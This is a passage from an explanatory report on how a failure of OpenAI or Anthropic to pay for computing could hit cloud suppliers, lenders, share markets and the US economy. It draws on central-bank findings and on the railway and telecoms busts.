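**CoreWeave** is in a similar position on a smaller scale, but it has no software business to fall back on. Tom's Hardware reports revenue of $2.58 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and a backlog of $104 billion, about ten times its annualised revenue. OpenAI's contracts could bring in up to $4.5 billion a year. If a major customer left, CoreWeave's lenders could also hold back cash from the contracts pledged to them.

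CoreWeave's customers also include Meta and Microsoft, which are much more likely to pay. It has the best record of renting out old chips, and Nvidia has agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion, or about seven months of CoreWeave's revenue. CoreWeave could probably survive the loss of one customer while chips are scarce. But a lasting fall in rents as large as the one in the invented example would threaten its solvency even if every current customer paid, because it must find new customers as contracts expire.

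**Microsoft** receives more from OpenAI than any other provider, but it can afford to lose that money. It earned $35.8 billion in net income in the quarter to June 2026, and losing $35 billion a year would cut its pre-tax profit by about a fifth. It could also reuse the capacity sooner than Oracle, because Azure and Microsoft's own Copilot products are short of computing. Azure's other customers have been adding about $20 billion of spending a year, and at that rate they would take about two years to fill the capacity OpenAI now uses. Microsoft's $329.1 billion of future leases would be harder to fill if OpenAI failed, but the loss would mainly reduce Microsoft's returns.

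**Amazon** could lose two large customers, and writing off its Anthropic shares might cost it more than the lost rent. Amazon's operations brought in $139.5 billion of cash in 2025, and AWS made $45.6 billion of operating profit. Losing $21 billion a year would take almost half of AWS's 2025 profit but would not stop Amazon from paying its debts. Amazon is spending more than it earns, so it would probably have to cut its building plans. Some of the capacity may also be hard to rent to others, because Anthropic uses many of Amazon's own Trainium chips and few other companies have written software for them.

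**Alphabet** has a similar problem with its TPUs, but if Anthropic left, it could move its own work onto the chips and stop renting capacity from SpaceX. Its larger risk is the $924 billion of purchases it has promised to make. If demand grew much more slowly than it expected, it could be left with several years of unwanted equipment even if every customer paid. That would reduce its returns for years, but Alphabet would become insolvent only if its advertising business also shrank badly.

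## Could losses spread to the financial system and the economy?

If OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay its suppliers, losses would spread beyond Oracle and CoreWeave. The largest would probably come from falling share prices, because households around the world own shares in AI companies directly or through pension and index funds. Losses on bonds and loans would be smaller. Banks have some protection because much of their exposure is through credit funds whose own investors lose money first.

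| Channel | Known size | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Over $4 trillion off Nasdaq companies in one week of November 2026 | Households, pension funds, foreign investors |
| Bonds of the largest cloud companies | Over $305 billion issued in 2026 | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds |
| Private-credit loans to AI companies | Over $200 billion around the start of 2026 | The credit funds' investors |
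| US bank loans to private-credit firms | About $300 billion in mid-2025, for all purposes | The credit funds' investors, then the banks |
| Orders for buildings and equipment | $720–740 billion of capex by four companies in 2026 | Builders, chipmakers and their workers |

The private-credit figure comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and the bank-loan figure comes from the rating agency Moody's. The rows overlap because some of the banks' $300 billion helps fund the $200 billion of AI loans.

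### Share prices and household spending

Bad news from a developer can lower its suppliers' share prices within minutes, long before any supplier loses revenue. Households that feel poorer then spend less. A common estimate is that Americans cut their yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar of lasting losses on shares.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that companies in the Nasdaq composite, an index with many technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the third week of November. If American households bore all of that loss and prices never recovered, their annual spending would fall by about $120 billion, or almost 0.4% of GDP. But foreign investors own some of the shares, and prices partly recovered within days.

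A full-scale crash would do far more damage. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in October 2025 that a fall as steep as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. If American households cut their annual spending by three cents for each dollar of wealth they lost, they would spend $600 billion a year less, a drop of nearly 2% of GDP that could cause a recession on its own.

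Investors who use borrowed money can make a fall in share prices steeper. In July 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that such borrowing had increased substantially in share markets. The Bank of England's *Opening remarks* (2026) from the same month discuss leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise a multiple of an index's daily return and mostly belong to small investors. A fund that promises double the return holds $200 of shares for every $100 of its investors' money. If the index falls 5.5% in a day, the shares are worth $189 and the investors' money $89. The fund must then sell $11 of shares to bring its holdings back to twice its investors' money. These funds are still small compared with ordinary ones, but they all have to sell on the same day, when prices are already falling.

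### Bonds, private credit and the banks

Some lenders have already lost money on paper. The extra interest that lenders want on Oracle's roughly ten-year bonds rose by 1.65 percentage points between February and November 2026, which implies that the bonds' price fell by about 12%. When interest rates on similar bonds rise, a bond's price falls by roughly the increase multiplied by the bond's duration, a measure of how many years the holder waits for payment. A ten-year bond has a duration of about seven years. Investors who keep the Oracle bonds until 2036 will still get all their money back if the company survives.

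CoreWeave's lenders are in a worse position. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's unsecured notes due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, for a yield of around 18%. That is roughly 13 percentage points more than the 4.7% or so on US government bonds of similar length. If buyers expected to lose 60 cents per dollar in a default, the extra yield would compensate them for a default risk of about 22% a year. The risk they expect is lower, because they also want to be paid for uncertainty, but the price shows serious doubt about whether CoreWeave will repay.

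Private-credit funds would absorb many losses before they reached a bank. Suppose a fund has made $10 billion of loans, using $6 billion from its investors and $4 billion from banks. If a fifth of the loans are to AI companies and those loans lose half their value, the investors lose $1 billion and the fund can still repay the banks in full. The banks would lose money only if the whole portfolio fell by more than 60%.

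Banks and funds can still disrupt construction by refusing to lend more. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that some private-credit funds have become more selective about AI projects and are trying to reduce their existing holdings. Faisal adds that Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly offered portfolios of AI loans to other investors, and that the Spanish bank BBVA is considering a deal to pass on the risk of about €500 million of data-centre loans. Such deals protect the banks but move the risk to investors about whom regulators have less information. Specialist AI clouds need new loans for every site, so a shortage of credit could stop construction before any developer missed a payment.

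Nobody outside the industry knows how much AI debt insurers and pension funds hold. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) reports that BIS officials wrote in March 2026 that AI financing arranged outside company balance sheets was increasing insurers' and credit funds' exposure to the largest cloud companies. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) argues that insurers, pension funds and private-credit investors would suffer much more than banks if AI revenue disappoints. The debt behind the largest companies' future leases is smaller than the $1.3 trillion of rent they have promised to pay, because rent also covers the landlords' profits and other costs.

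Insurers can usually wait for a bond to recover, since most policyholders don't withdraw their money all at once. But if a rating agency downgrades a bond to junk, many insurers must hold more capital against it or sell it. Oracle is one S&P downgrade away from junk status.

### What regulators found

The Bank of England gave its most detailed warning on 26 November 2026, in its half-yearly report on the financial system. It judged that AI investment was supporting global growth but that the scale of borrowing was making the financial system more vulnerable. According to Faisal, the Bank looked at six companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

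The Bank expected the six companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. AI companies, counting chipmakers and data-centre operators, are borrowing more than the British government. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) puts AI debt issued in 2026 by the start of October at about $450 billion. That figure probably covers a wider group of borrowers than the Bank's six.

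The most quoted figure is the Bank's estimate that the six companies could owe slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit. The estimate is higher than Bloomberg's $3 trillion mainly because it adds existing debts, guarantees and SpaceX. The Bank did not forecast losses of $4 trillion. Alphabet, one of the strongest borrowers, accounts for more than a quarter of the total.

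AI borrowing may also hurt people who own no AI shares or bonds. The Bank thinks this borrowing may be pushing up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates around the world. Each extra tenth of a percentage point in interest on $30 trillion of US government debt would eventually cost taxpayers about $30 billion a year.

Reuters reported that the Bank of England still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures after the autumn falls, and dependent on AI companies earning the profits investors expect. A year earlier, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) compared American valuations to those of the dot-com boom. The Bank also expected AI companies to spend more than $5 trillion over five years and to raise about half of it from outside investors.

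Hedge funds made the autumn falls worse by reducing their borrowing, though the Bank found little effect on other markets. In a larger fall, these funds might have to sell their most liquid assets, including government bonds. Those sales could raise governments' borrowing costs just as their tax revenue fell. The Bank also found that complex financing through special-purpose vehicles and guarantees made it harder to judge whether companies could meet their obligations.

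On the same day, the Bank completed a review that lowers large British banks' capital requirements. According to Radar Digital, the 2026 measures together reduce these requirements by about 0.5% of the banks' risk-weighted assets, or at least £8 billion. Lowering them while warning about AI debt makes sense only if most of the risk lies outside the banks. The Bank did judge that the British financial system remained resilient.

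Other institutions largely agree about where the risk lies. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) found in November that banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could lose money through their close links with other financial firms. It also warned that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. According to Faisal, market contacts in the US Federal Reserve's latest stability report named AI as a risk more often than anything else. Their answers show how worried they are but are a poor guide to how likely a crash is.

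In January 2026, the IMF estimated that a moderate drop in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points. The world economy was growing at a little over 3%, so growth would slow, but not enough to cause a global recession.

### How much US growth depends on AI spending

Estimates of AI's share of American growth vary widely, mostly because economists differ in how they treat imports. GDP includes investment but subtracts imports, so imported servers add nothing to it directly.

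The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that AI-related investment accounted for about 39% of growth in the first three quarters of the year. Neither estimate subtracts imported equipment. After subtracting it, the research firm MRB Partners put AI's share of growth at 20–25%, and economists at Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution for 2025 at close to zero.

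A rough calculation for 2026 falls between these views. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan to spend about $317 billion more on capex than in 2025, equal to 1% of US GDP. Suppose they spend 80% of the increase in the United States, and 60% of that pays for imports:

$317 billion × 0.8 × 0.4 = about $101 billion

That adds about a third of a percentage point to growth. The figure would be higher if it included Oracle and the specialist AI clouds, but lower if it were adjusted for rising chip and memory prices.

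The same adjustment limits the damage from a fall in spending. If the four companies halved their spending from about $730 billion, American output would fall by about $117 billion on these assumptions, or almost 0.4% of GDP. Builders and electrical contractors would lose work, and shops and restaurants near their sites would lose business. US imports would fall by about $175 billion, and much of that loss would fall on Taiwan and South Korea. South Korea's main share index fell 7.57% on 15 October 2026, which Gibson attributes to worries about AI investment and American inflation.

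A halt in construction would probably slow the American economy without causing a recession by itself, but it could cause one if the stock market crashed at the same time.

### Three market falls in 2026

On 8 October, suppliers' shares fell after the *Financial Times* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at almost $50 billion rather than $70 billion. During the day, CNBC recorded falls of 8% for CoreWeave, 6% for Oracle, Intel and the server maker Super Micro, 5% for AMD and Broadcom, and 3% for Nvidia, according to Cape Fear Advisors. None of these companies mentioned OpenAI in a regulatory filing that day or the next, so investors were not reacting to new information from the suppliers.

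The falls in share prices suggest that investors value suppliers partly on OpenAI's revenue. CoreWeave and Oracle depend on OpenAI more than Nvidia does, and their shares fell further. But Intel has no large published contract with OpenAI, and its shares fell as much as Oracle's, so some investors were probably selling AI shares in general. The lower figure was due more to a difference in counting methods than to any loss of revenue.

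The Nasdaq's 5.5% fall on 5 November was much broader. It left the index about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about AI financing and returns, and to the possibility that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Because the fall had several causes, it is weak evidence about either developer. It is better evidence of how well the financial system copes with a large fall, since three weeks later the Bank of England found only limited effects outside the share market.

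On 4 December, investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 20% below its own plan. Forlini reports that CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia 8%. A hostile Senate hearing for Nvidia's Jensen Huang the day before also hurt Nvidia's shares. On 8 October, Nvidia had fallen three-eighths as much as CoreWeave. At that ratio, Nvidia would have fallen about 4.5% in December, so the hearing may explain much of the remaining 3.5 percentage points. This is only a guess, because it rests on two days' prices and because bad news for Nvidia also hurts CoreWeave, which relies on Nvidia's support.

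Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day. Investors would probably have sold them too if they had concluded that demand for AI was collapsing, so they may have expected OpenAI's customers to move to Anthropic. Suppliers could then replace some of their lost revenue, though Oracle would still have a $300 billion contract with a weaker OpenAI.

### How the railway and telecoms booms ended

British railway companies in the 1840s raised most of their money from shareholders. Investors paid a small deposit and had to supply the rest when the company asked for it. These demands peaked in 1847, after a poor harvest had forced Britain to pay for large food imports. A financial panic followed in October. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved, but Britain still had around 6,000 miles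 of railway in 1850, three times as much as in 1843.

American railways relied more on bonds, and their collapse did more harm to banks. In September 1873, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. Other banks failed in the panic that followed, dozens of railways defaulted, and the country entered a long depression. New owners later ran trains on many of the same tracks.

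Telecoms companies in the late 1990s borrowed from bond investors, banks and their suppliers. When the American operator WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, partly because of accounting fraud, it had about $41 billion of debt. Most of its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. The Nasdaq fell 78% between 2000 and 2002. Yet the 2001 recession was mild and the largest American banks survived. Singapore's ST Telemedia bought 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on undersea cables, for $250 million. Internet companies then used the cheap fibre that the failed operators left behind to grow.

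These booms suggest that losses do the most harm when banks or heavily indebted investors bear them. By that standard, the AI boom was fairly safe while the largest technology companies paid with their own cash, and it has become less safe as they have borrowed more. But Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have large profits from other businesses, which neither WorldCom nor the Northern Pacific had. Oracle and the specialist AI clouds are more like those earlier borrowers.

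The AI boom differs most from the railway and fibre booms in how long its assets last. Railway track and fibre can last for decades, but servers, which account for around 60% of spending in this boom, last about six years. If construction stopped in 2027, later companies would inherit buildings, power plants and grid connections, along with a large stock of chips that would soon be out of date. They would have to buy more chips before they could benefit from most of the cheap buildings.

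Governments and central banks may also have less room to respond than they did in 2001, when the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. In November 2026, the ECB reported that major central banks were raising rates because of higher energy prices and inflation, and that government debt was already high in many advanced economies. A collapse in AI spending would reduce inflation and make rate cuts easier, but central banks would start with inflation too high.

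### Would a government step in?

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was looking for support from banks, private equity and perhaps government. She described the government's possible role as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Such a guarantee would let OpenAI borrow more cheaply, because taxpayers would repay its lenders if it could not.

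Friar withdrew the word "backstop" within hours and said that OpenAI was not seeking one. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the United States had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

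OpenAI had, however, asked for other kinds of help in an October 2025 letter to the White House. It wanted a wider tax credit that would cover AI data centres and servers, along with grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of equipment such as transformers. Altman said that supporting American chip factories was different from guaranteeing OpenAI's debts. The difference matters to taxpayers because the government can estimate the cost of a tax credit in advance, whereas a guarantee costs little until a crisis.

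No federal guarantee for OpenAI's data centres was publicly known as of early December 2026. Nvidia has taken on part of the guarantor's role by guaranteeing up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus. The government supports the boom indirectly. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Energy guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan for power lines and lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy.

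Sacks's statement does not bind later administrations, and it covers only company rescues. If a crash disrupted the market for government bonds, the Federal Reserve would probably buy bonds and lend to financial firms, as it did in March 2020. Developers could still fail, but diversified lenders would lose less. An administration that considered a developer vital to national security might go further, as the government did in August 2025 when it took a roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel.
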